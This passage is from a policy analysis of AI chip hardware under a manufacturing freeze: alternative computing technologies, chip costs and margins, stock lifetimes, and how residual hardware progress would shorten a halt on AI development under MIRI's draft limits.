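Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors switched per operation. Each transistor charges one wire, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew random values from it many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for number format. The one-standard-deviation range is wide, from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

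A 207-fold improvement in performance per watt would take 18 years at the recent rate of 34% a year, and most of that gain would need smaller transistors. The estimate assumes that the average wire could shrink from about 240 nm to somewhere between 12.5 and 190 nm, and that switching a transistor could take 10⁻¹⁸ joules or less. Today's transistors take at least 100 times that.

Designers could still lower the voltage on a frozen process. Reducing it from 0.7 volts to 0.24, the middle of the range in Ho and colleagues' model, would cut switching energy by a factor of eight. With today's transistors and wire lengths, and middle values for everything else, the model's formula gives roughly 11 times the H100's efficiency instead of 207 times. The chips would also run slowly.

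The loss would take a long time to appear. According to an industry roadmap cited by Ho and colleagues, the spacing of transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, even without a freeze.

Their limit applies to digital chips that separate memory from logic and lose the energy used in each switching operation as heat. Most of the alternatives differ in at least one of these ways.

### Analog computing inside memory

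Ordinary chips spend much of their energy fetching a model's weights. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, such as how well the cell conducts electricity. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, so the current through each cell is the input times the weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore does many multiplications and sums the results in one step, without moving the weights.

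The American start-up EnCharge uses capacitors instead of conducting cells. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's EN100 card performs 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or 24 trillion per joule. The H100 performs 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. But the EN100 figures are company specifications, and EnCharge hasn't said which number format it used or published any benchmarks. EnCharge's chief executive cites 150 trillion operations per joule for the matrix multiplication alone, so most of the efficiency advantage is lost to the energy used by the rest of the card. The chip reportedly uses a 16 nm process.

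Large models don't fit in the analog arrays, so their weights have to come from ordinary memory, which on the EN100 supplies only 68 gigabytes per second. Peddie calculates that this limits a 7-billion-parameter model to about 10 tokens per second. Matching one H100's bandwidth would take 49 EN100 cards, drawing about 400 watts in total. For generating text, they would therefore use around 40% less power than the H100, a far smaller saving than one would expect from the headline figures.

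Denser memory could help. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem, another start-up, has sent the fab a 12 nm design that holds 64 million 4-bit weights. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,100 of these chips. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an IBM test circuit that computes inside stacked flash memory and fits 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, the same model would need the area of about 18 full-sized dies.

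Training on analog hardware is harder than inference because it changes the weights continually. Writing to analog cells is imprecise, their values drift, and many types wear out. The 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* suggests using analog hardware mainly for inference and limited fine-tuning, and conventional chips for full training.

One Chinese start-up, 安纳智芯, is targeting training anyway. Its AX100 chip solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds, which suits training methods that take fewer but better-aimed steps. According to the Chinese trade site RFID World, the company says updating a transformer with 2.7 million parameters took 56% fewer resources this way. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 200,000 times as many parameters.

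### Why conversion uses up the gain

The rest of a computer is digital, so an analog circuit needs converters at both ends. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives the power a converter draws:

power = energy per step × 2^(number of bits) × conversions per second

Each extra bit of precision doubles the power an analog-to-digital converter uses. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) puts a fast converter at about 50 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per step. An 8-bit conversion has 256 steps, so it takes 12.8 picojoules, as much energy as 36 operations on an H100.

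An analog chip can still use less energy than an H100 if each conversion covers enough arithmetic. If an array adds up 128 products before converting the result, the conversion is spread over 256 operations and adds only 0.05 picojoules to each, compared with the H100's total of 0.35. Converting to 12-bit results would add 0.8 picojoules per operation, which is more than the H100's total.

The number of bits the result needs is therefore crucial. The exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers can take 23 bits, and an 8-bit converter discards most of them. Larger arrays spread each conversion over more operations, but they also add up more terms, so they need a more precise converter.

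The floating-point formats that AI developers now favour make this worse. They represent numbers of widely varying sizes, and an analog array has to fit all those numbers on one scale. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, propose adjusting the scale inside the array. In their model this adds four bits of range without using more energy, but they haven't shown it on a large system.

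### Optical processors

Optical processors multiply by sending light through a mesh of adjustable components that change its strength. Once the mesh is set, the multiplication happens as light passes through, and the chip doesn't have to charge a wire for every intermediate result.

The best-documented complete processor comes from the American company Lightmatter. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second from 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, about twice the figure for Nvidia's V100 but less than the H100's 1.4 trillion. The V100 is the fairer comparison because the processor's digital control chips are made on a 12 nm process, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025). The processor ran image-recognition networks and a very small language model with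 accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic.

The four optical cores in Lightmatter's processor hold about 65,000 weights at a time, so they would have to be reloaded about a million times for each pass through a 70-billion-parameter model. Processing many tokens per reload reduces the number of reloads per token, but the converters still have to translate between digital and analog signals for every token. Lightmatter notes that the energy used by optical computing rises exponentially with precision. The company now concentrates on optical links between ordinary chips.

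Other companies are still trying. In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT replaced an attention layer in a language model with a calculation done with light, while an AMD GPU ran alongside. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* gives no energy measurement and says commercial systems will follow in the second half of 2027.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips keep memory beside their artificial neurons, which send signals only when there is something to transmit. This saves energy when most neurons are inactive. The savings are smaller in training on large batches of text, because neurons are inactive much less of the time.

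Intel's Hala Point system contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. The largest language-model test on Loihi 2, described in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), is much smaller than Hala Point. It uses a 370-million-parameter model designed to avoid matrix multiplication, with one of its 24 blocks on each chip. The paper's speed and energy figures are partly estimates from a preliminary version. At about 15 million parameters per chip, a 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly four Hala Points just to run.

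Loihi 2 uses the Intel 4 process, which depends on EUV, so a rollback would stop its production. Intel could move the design to an older process, but each chip would hold fewer neurons.

### Superconducting logic

At about −269 °C, some metals carry current without resistance, and switches called Josephson junctions can flip using very little energy. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports a memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy physics allows, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

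Cooling cancels much of this gain. The laws of thermodynamics require at least 70 watts of refrigeration power to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, and real refrigerators need several times more. A gain of thousands of times might remain for the cooled circuits, but ordinary memory outside the refrigerator would use as much energy as before.

Size is a bigger obstacle. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) found no earlier generative AI model running on superconducting circuits, and it cites a brain-inspired superconducting chip with about 100,000 junctions. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. Junctions are typically hundreds of nanometres across, so old lithography can print them, but their size also makes it hard to fit enough memory for a large model.

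### Reversible computing

When an ordinary transistor switches, it turns the electrical energy on its wire into heat. A reversible chip moves the charge in gradually and then returns most of it to a power supply that can reuse it. To do that, the chip has to undo each calculation after using the result, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, and this takes extra circuits.

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, built a 22 nm test chip called Ice River with the energy-recycling supply on the chip. Its adder circuit had an energy-recovery factor of 1.41, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. This is consistent with the power saving of around 30% reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Vaire deliberately kept the logic simple, as co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, so the chip is a long way from being an AI processor.

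*RENESIS* describes energy per operation as falling roughly in proportion to the chip's speed, so a chip at half speed uses about half the energy per operation. AI work can be split among many chips, and Quanta Magazine (2025) describes using more of them to make up for the lower speed.

Whether that saves money depends on the price of chips. Suppose a reversible version of the H100 ran at half speed and used half the electricity per operation. Operators would save up to $1,840 over five years but would need twice as much logic and packaging, which would add about $830 at manufacturing cost. If Nvidia charged in proportion to the number of chips, however, the extra chip would cost $26,000, so reversible computing can't pay for itself at current prices. The extra circuits would reduce the saving further.

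### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic chips draw random samples using electrical noise, which digital chips use energy to suppress. Digital chips have to imitate random sampling with a lot of arithmetic. Image generators rely heavily on this sampling, and ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, says that the start-up Normal Computing is designing its chips for image and video generation.

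Language models mostly multiply matrices, so they have to change to suit this hardware. Extropic, an American start-up, designed language models in which each output depends on only four inputs, whereas an output in an ordinary layer might depend on thousands. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates a more than 100-fold energy saving over GPUs for inference, but this was not measured on a complete system. A companion FPGA has to do the steps that the thermodynamic chip can't. Early access to the Z1 card begins in 2027, according to Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware*.

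*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), which has a co-author at Normal Computing, calls the efficiency advantage a hypothesis. It also derives theoretical lower limits on the product of energy, time and error, so more accurate samples require more energy, more time or both.

### From laboratory to factory

In 1984, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, recommended reversible logic as a way to save energy. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have since made test chips, but none has produced a competitive processor. Vaire's theoretical ceiling is a 4,000-fold gain, and FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Going from a 30% saving on an adder to such a chip within two years would be remarkable.

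EnCharge has moved faster. Its key laboratory result dates from 2017 and it announced its chip in 2025, but it still hadn't published a shipping date by November 2026. EUV took about 13 years to go from the first demonstration machines to large-scale production.

Even conventional transistors take around five years to go from demonstration to significant revenue. IBM showed a 2 nm chip in 2021, and TSMC's 2 nm process began to earn significant revenue only in 2026. IBM expects its first chip below 1 nm to reach the market in five years at the earliest (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). Unconventional hardware needs new software, and often new models, as well as new factories or manufacturing recipes, so five years looks like a minimum and ten to fifteen seems more typical.

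### The case for a surprise

Pessimistic forecasts have been wrong too. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that current leaking through idle transistors would dominate chips' power use by the end of the decade. Then a new transistor shape, the FinFET, cut leakage by orders of magnitude.

AI is also becoming better suited to analog hardware. If 4-bit results were good enough, converters would need a sixteenth of the energy they use at 8 bits, and analog chips would come out much better in the calculation above.

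A freeze would give the alternatives a further advantage. They now compete with chips that get 34% more efficient each year, or 4.3 times as efficient over five years. A new chip that starts out eight times as efficient as ordinary chips but takes five years to reach the market is only about twice as efficient when it arrives. If ordinary chips improved more slowly, the new chip would keep more of its lead, and investors would have more reason to fund its development.

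The largest gains might come from giving up flexibility. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes analog hardware that can run only one model and argues that it could improve energy efficiency, speed and density by orders of magnitude. The proposal is theoretical and, like Taalas's chips, would help only with inference.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for new kinds of hardware but accepts that GPUs and similar chips still have the advantage in speed and software for training. Planners can reasonably assume that the alternatives will add nothing to the residual rate for training in the first five years of a freeze. That assumption would be much less safe after ten years.

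### What a rollback or a research ban would stop

Apart from Loihi 2, every example with a known process is made at 12 nm or older, so closing fabs at 7 nm and newer wouldn't stop their production.

| Approach | Process or feature size | If fabs at 7 nm and newer closed | Similar research with other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | 12–22 nm | Open | Flash and other memory |
| Optical | 12 nm control chips | Open | Telecommunications |
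| Brain-inspired | Intel 4 | Needs a new version | Robotics, neuroscience |
| Superconducting | Hundreds of nanometres | Open | Quantum computers, sensors |
| Reversible | 22 nm | Open | Low-power sensors and phones |
| Thermodynamic | CMOS at very low voltage | Probably open | Scientific simulation |

A research restriction like MIRI's would affect these technologies differently because they are at different stages of development. Analog chips are close enough to production that companies could probably make existing designs without further research, so a ban would mainly prevent newer designs. Optical processors and thermodynamic chips still need better designs to be useful for large models. A ban could stop nearly all progress towards using superconducting and reversible computing for AI, because almost everything required still has to be invented.

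Enforcement would be hardest where the same research has other purposes. *RENESIS*, for example, is a design tool for reversible circuits that is presented as useful for wireless sensors and other battery-powered devices. Optical research is equally hard to classify, since a better light modulator could be used in a telephone network or an AI processor. Inspectors could identify the purpose more easily once a company ordered thousands of wafers. But they would need a definition of AI chips that covers unusual designs, including superconducting ones with features larger than the 28 nm cutoff in MIRI's draft.

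## Would chip prices fall or rise after a freeze?

Better designs and cheaper wafers lower the cost of making AI chips, but buyers pay about five times that cost. If freezing the manufacturing process let competitors cut into Nvidia's profits, prices could fall by a third to a half without further technical progress. If a freeze limited output instead, prices would probably rise, because buyers already want more chips than the industry can make.

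### Production cost and selling price

The best public breakdown is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which covers a Blackwell chip.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 |
| Logic dies | $900 |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $500 |
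| Total | $6,400 |
| Selling price | $30,000–40,000 |

The least certain production cost is the loss from failed packaging, which could be between $420 and $1,700. If a package fails its final test, Nvidia loses the logic dies and memory inside it, and Epoch AI could only narrow the share of packages that pass to between 65% and 95%. Nvidia's older H200 costs about $3,480 to make, so production cost nearly doubled in one generation.

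Gross margin is the share of a price left after production costs. It is about 80% for the B200, while Nvidia reported 74.8% for the whole company in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The company's figure is lower partly because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, whose other parts probably have lower margins.

Nvidia's newest system has a similar margin. TrendForce puts the parts in a Vera Rubin rack at about $2.1 million, while Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies pay $7.8 million for the rack, according to Tom's Hardware. The difference is about 73% of the price. PC Gamer points out that the $7.8 million is what customers pay, though some coverage called it a production cost.

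### If profits fell to normal

A chip's price follows from its production cost and the seller's margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The table starts from Nvidia's current 74.8% and holds production costs constant.

| New gross margin | Fall in price | Gain in price-performance | Yearly gain if spread over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 1.2 times | 4% |
| 60% | 37% | 1.6 times | 10% |
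| 50% | 50% | 2.0 times | 15% |
| 40% | 58% | 2.4 times | 19% |

AMD earns a margin of about 50%, so that is a reasonable figure for an ordinary chip designer. At that margin, a B200 would sell for $12,800, and buyers would get 2.3 to 3.1 times as much computing per dollar. The gain is larger than in the table because Nvidia's margin on the chip alone is higher than its overall margin.

Nvidia could afford to halve its prices. If it had sold the same products at half the price in its latest quarter, it would still have made an operating profit of about $20 billion. But prices can fall this way only once, and halving them would double price-performance, which equals less than two years of progress at Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year.

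### Why a process ceiling could cut margins

Nvidia can charge so much partly because it releases a better chip before competitors have matched the last one. If fabrication were frozen, Nvidia would gradually run out of large design improvements, and competitors could copy the ones that worked. They could also order chips from the same fabs, on a process that would no longer be new.

Google is already a significant competitor to Nvidia. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s and Google shipped the equivalent of 976,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped about 580,000. Google also gets its own chips without paying Nvidia's margin.

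However, competition has barely reduced Nvidia's margin so far. The margin is slightly higher than it was a year earlier, when it was 73.4%. Nvidia expects 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but more expensive memory probably explains that better than competition does. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. These orders reserve scarce parts that competitors need, and many developers have built their software around Nvidia's chips.

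Nvidia's margin after five years of a process ceiling therefore seems more likely to be about 60% than 50%. If governments also froze chip design, competitors couldn't legally catch up, and Nvidia might keep most of its margin.

### The shortages of 2026

All of this assumes that chipmakers can produce enough, which they couldn't in 2026. CNAS, an American think tank, found that chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on building AI data centres. TSMC's chief executive said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. Use of its 3 nm lines rose from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance.

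Memory was in even shorter supply. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Li and Bye (2026) write in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that high-bandwidth memory was still limiting AI chip output in October 2026. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 assumes that this memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein analysts expect the next generation to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, a B200 would cost almost $14,000 to make.

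Higher prices can cancel out technical progress. A Rubin rack costs nearly twice as much as the previous generation's $4 million rack. Nvidia measured up to twice the training speed in its own tests, so a dollar spent on whole racks may buy almost no more training than before.

CNAS, using data from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, found in May 2026 that H100s cost more to rent than they had several years earlier, even though better chips had arrived and supply was growing fast. If a freeze had held output flat, rents would presumably have risen much more.

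Spending on AI chips has been growing by roughly 70% a year. If that continued while the computing power sold each year stayed constant, the price per unit of computing would rise at the same rate. This is an upper limit on the price increase, because buyers would give up long before five years of such increases.

If a freeze limited process technology but not production volume, shortages should ease eventually, because companies could keep building fabs for existing processes. But each fab takes two to four years to build, and chipmakers are cautious about expanding. During the pandemic, customers who feared shortages ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers who believed the orders built too much. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which is a large part of why they couldn't meet demand in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory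 shortage could last until 2030.

A rollback would also cause a shortage. Moving today's AI chips to 14 nm would roughly double their cost, but buyers would bid the price well above that cost until manufacturers had equipped enough 14 nm lines. Other industries would also be bidding for 14 nm production. The chip shortage of 2021 cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion, often because they lacked chips worth a few dollars.

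### Chips freed by a training ban

Governments might combine a freeze with a ban on large training runs, which would free some chips for other uses. Median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI. OpenAI split its computing about evenly that year between research and serving customers. If the other four did the same, banning all research and training at the five companies would free about 3 million H100-equivalents.

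The ban would have released about two months' supply of chips, given that the industry sold 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. A ban on only the largest runs would free much less, because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and smaller tests.

Customers would probably use up the freed chips quickly. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

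The ban's effect on expectations could be larger. Companies buy chips partly because they expect next year's models to attract more customers. If models stopped improving, orders might fall within months, and fabs and memory makers that had just expanded would have to cut prices. But existing models could keep gaining users for years, so it is hard to say whether demand would shrink or just grow more slowly.

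### How long would existing chips last?

If production stopped, supply would be limited to the chips that already exist. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI. This count compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while MIRI's draft treaty uses 16-bit speed, but the choice makes little difference for most chips. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would sell another 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate forecast that Nvidia alone would make 23 million in 2026, since Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

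More than 60% of the stock would be less than a year old when a stop began, and most of it would be in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A production stop would preserve that imbalance, which could make China less willing to agree to one.

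Developers normally stop using a chip for their best models long before it breaks. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. With no newer chips to buy, owners would have a strong reason to keep running the old ones until they failed.

Good data on failures are scarce. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty high-bandwidth memory. That is about 9 interruptions per 100 chips a year. Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so permanent failures should be rarer, at least while the chips are young.

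If a constant share of chips fails permanently each year, then:

surviving stock = original stock × (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

| Permanent failures per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 million | 43 million |
| 5% | 41 million | 32 million |
| 9% | 33 million | 21 million |
| 5%, rising to 15% after year five | 41 million | 18 million |

At 5%, the surviving chips after ten years would have twice the computing power that was running at the end of 2025. Even in the last row, slightly more remains than was running then. A production stop would therefore end growth in computing power, but wear alone would take decades to eliminate the existing chips.

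Repairs would help keep existing hardware running. Technicians can't replace a failed memory stack inside a package, but they can replace power supplies, fans and cables, which factories would still make. They can also move working chips out of broken servers and run them at lower power, which reduces wear. Replacing network equipment could become difficult if the freeze covered the specialised chips that link AI servers.

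### Second-hand prices

A production stop would also make used chips much more valuable, even if rents stayed the same. What a chip is worth depends on how long it will go on earning:

value = yearly income after electricity ÷ (interest rate + yearly decline in income)

If better chips give buyers 49% more for their money each year, an old chip's rental income should fall by about a third a year. Adding 5% a year for failures brings the annual decline to 36%. At 10% interest, the chip is worth 2.2 years of income. Without new chips, only failures reduce its income, and the same chip is worth 6.7 years of income, or three times as much. But H100 rents haven't been falling by a third a year, so the jump from today's prices would probably be smaller.

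A process ceiling would work against price cuts by keeping new chips competitive for longer. If yearly improvement slowed to 20%, a new chip would be worth about 50% more to its buyer. Nvidia could charge for that extra value while chips were scarce, but once supply caught up, competition would push prices back towards production cost.

### Gaming cards

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. Consumer graphics cards can do the same arithmetic and are much cheaper. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 for $1,599, is made on a 5 nm-class process and has 76 billion transistors, nearly as many as the H100. It performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, or a sixth when it stores running totals in the higher-precision format that training usually needs. Even then, it offers almost three times the H100's peak speed per dollar. The H100's better memory and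 packaging add perhaps $2,000 to its production cost, so most of the price difference is margin.

AI companies still prefer the H100 because the gaming card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with other cards at a small fraction of the speed. Nvidia's driver licence also forbids using its gaming cards in data centres.

If people own 100 million cards modern enough to be useful, averaging a tenth of an H100's speed, those cards would nominally add 10 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the dedicated stock. Most of them are in separate homes with slow connections, so they could run small models but not train a large one together efficiently. To match 100,000 H100s, a developer would have to collect about 600,000 RTX 4090s, which would draw 270 megawatts instead of 70 and would be hard to hide.

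In a long freeze, new gaming cards matter more than old ones. A production stop limited to data-centre chips would leave new gaming cards on sale, and a manufacturer could add memory and faster connections with each release. Unless governments limited what gaming cards can do, the stop would gradually come to restrict only how chips are labelled.

### Could the factories restart?

Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that advanced chipmaking will become unsustainable if AI revenue disappears, because other customers don't want to pay for increasingly expensive chips. Kumar was worried about an AI bust, and the signs of stalling progress cited in the article have not held up, but a production stop would remove the same revenue.

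The argument looks overstated for logic fabs. AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025. Their share has grown since, but phone and computer makers could take over much of the capacity. Mature fabs would lose even less, mainly orders for the power and control chips in AI servers. Their owners have already paid for most of the machines, so these fabs can keep running at low prices.

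Memory makers are much more exposed. Spending on components for the main Western AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers could switch those lines to ordinary DRAM, but the same wafers would then yield three or four times as many gigabytes. The extra supply would lower prices for phone buyers, but it could ruin the manufacturers. Earlier gluts helped reduce the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

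A sudden stop would hurt Nvidia too. It has $390 billion in supply commitments, more than three years of its current production costs, and would owe money for parts it couldn't use. Unless governments paid compensation, either Nvidia or its suppliers would bear enormous losses.

After a few years without orders, packaging lines would have lost their specialists, and memory makers would be reluctant to build for AI again. Restarting could take as long as building new capacity does now, or longer. A government that wanted a temporary stop would have to pay to keep some packaging and memory lines working. Inspectors would have to watch those lines closely, because anyone planning to break the agreement would need them first.

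## How much would the remaining hardware progress shorten a halt?

The hardware progress that continues despite a freeze would shorten a halt on AI development by less than a year if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the most widely quoted rate. If governments had nearly stopped algorithmic progress, the same hardware progress could shorten the halt by about eight years. Both figures assume that a developer who breaks the halt can at first afford a hundredth of the computation needed for a dangerous system.

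### The residual rate under each freeze

The table gives estimated gains in price-performance, with ranges in brackets. These estimates are rough judgements based on the evidence above, not published figures. One-time gains, such as a better circuit or a cut in Nvidia's profits, would mostly arrive in the first five years, while lasting gains, such as slowly falling manufacturing costs, would continue after that.

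| Freeze | One-time change | Lasting yearly gain | Yearly average over the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process ceiling | × 2.7 (1.5 to 4) | 2% (1% to 4%) | 25% (10% to 37%) |
| Process ceiling and design freeze | × 1.1 (1.0 to 1.3) | 2% (1% to 4%) | 4% (1% to 10%) |
| Rollback to 14 nm | ÷ 1.9, then × 1.7 (1.3 to 2.5) | 2% (1% to 4%) | 0% (−6% to 10%) |
| Production stop | No new AI chips for sale | None | None |

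Under a process ceiling, better chip design would improve price-performance by a factor of 1.7 and smaller profit margins would improve it by a further factor of 1.6, so almost half of the improvement would come from sellers charging less. A design freeze would remove the gain from design and most of the gain from margins. After a rollback to 14 nm, better designs would take about five years to make up for the initial loss, and shortages would probably keep margins high.

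A rollback combined with a design freeze would be harsher than anything in the table except a production stop. Fabs could make only AI chips originally designed for old processes, such as Nvidia's V100, whose speed times bit length is about an eighth of the H100's.

The lasting gain is small because logic wafers are a minor part of a chip's cost, and high-bandwidth memory, the largest part, hasn't been getting cheaper.

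The table covers only the price and peak speed of chips, to avoid counting any gain twice. It leaves out better software, which could get about 1.5 times as much training work out of each chip under any of these freezes.

Compared with real cases, 25% a year under a process ceiling looks plausible, though perhaps a little high. Nvidia achieved 13–24% with Maxwell and about 27% from Hopper to Blackwell in 8-bit work, and Huawei achieved about 16% under export controls.

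One forecast suggests that these estimates for the later years could be too low. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected hardware to improve by at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, or 36% a year, even without a freeze. They based this on long-run trends and the lack of a real successor to the transistor. Recent progress has been faster, at 49% a year according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take less than 12 years.

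Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected most of the gain to come from chip design. If they are right, design alone could provide more than a tenfold gain over 15 years. The table implies only a 3.7-fold gain over the same period under a process ceiling, even counting the effect of lower margins. Its estimate is lower because it assumes that designers mostly won't keep finding ideas as good as the tensor core.

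### A formula for the length of a halt

Suppose a dangerous system needs far more computation than a developer outside the halt can afford. Three things can close the gap. Algorithms can improve so that the system needs less computation, hardware can get cheaper, and the developer can spend more. If each changes at a constant rate:

years = ln(gap) ÷ (ln a + ln h + ln b)

The gap is the computation needed for the dangerous ability divided by the computation the developer can afford at the start. The other letters are yearly factors: *a* for algorithms, *h* for hardware price-performance and *b* for the budget. A factor of 1 means no change, and its logarithm is zero.

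With a hundredfold gap and a constant budget, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | No hardware progress | 10% a year | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 times | 25 years | 17 years | 8 years |
| None | No end | 48 years | 12 years |

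Hardware progress matters most in the lower rows, where algorithms improve more slowly. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so each closes a share of the gap proportional to the logarithm of its annual growth factor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, hardware progress of 49% a year closes about a quarter of the gap, and stopping it completely lengthens the halt by about a year. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, hardware closes more than two-thirds of the gap, and stopping its progress adds 17 years.

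The formula needs a small change to allow for one-time gains. If these arrive before the halt ends, they simply make the gap smaller:

years = (ln(gap) − ln(one-time gain)) ÷ (ln a + ln h + ln b)

Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year and better software adds its one-time factor of 1.5 in every case. A hundredfold gap would last about 7 years without a hardware freeze and 16 years under a process ceiling. It would last 20 years if governments also froze chip design, 21 years after a rollback to 14 nm and 23 years under a production stop. The process ceiling, the mildest freeze, therefore adds more than half as much time as the production stop, the strictest.

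A growing budget can greatly shorten a halt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. A developer whose budget grew that fast would shorten the 17-year halt in the table to less than four years. A secret project probably couldn't sustain that growth for long, but a government that openly left the agreement might.

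The size of the gap is also a guess, but errors in it matter less than one might expect. A gap ten times as wide adds 2.1 years to the halt if algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware doesn't improve. It adds about 8 years if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year and hardware by 10% a year.

### What MIRI's limits would do

MIRI's draft agreement limits the size of training runs and the number of chips anyone can use without inspectors. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

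Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents can go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. An owner could also break the training ban on an unmonitored cluster, but reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take the whole cluster two years.

These limits are on the number of operations, so cheaper chips don't loosen them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly a million dollars today, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and it would be just as illegal at a tenth of that price.

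Cheaper chips would let more people afford to break the rules. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. After five years, the same capacity would cost about $68,000 if price-performance improved by 49% a year, about $170,000 under the process ceiling in the first table, and about $310,000 at 10% a year. Few individuals would spend $310,000 on chips, but more could spend $68,000, the price of an expensive car.

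The $500,000 price for 16 H100-equivalents is already out of date. At the average price-performance of late 2025, they cost about $180,000, because Blackwell chips were better value than H100s. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips now exceed the limit, so inspectors will increasingly have to look for single machines instead of rows of racks.

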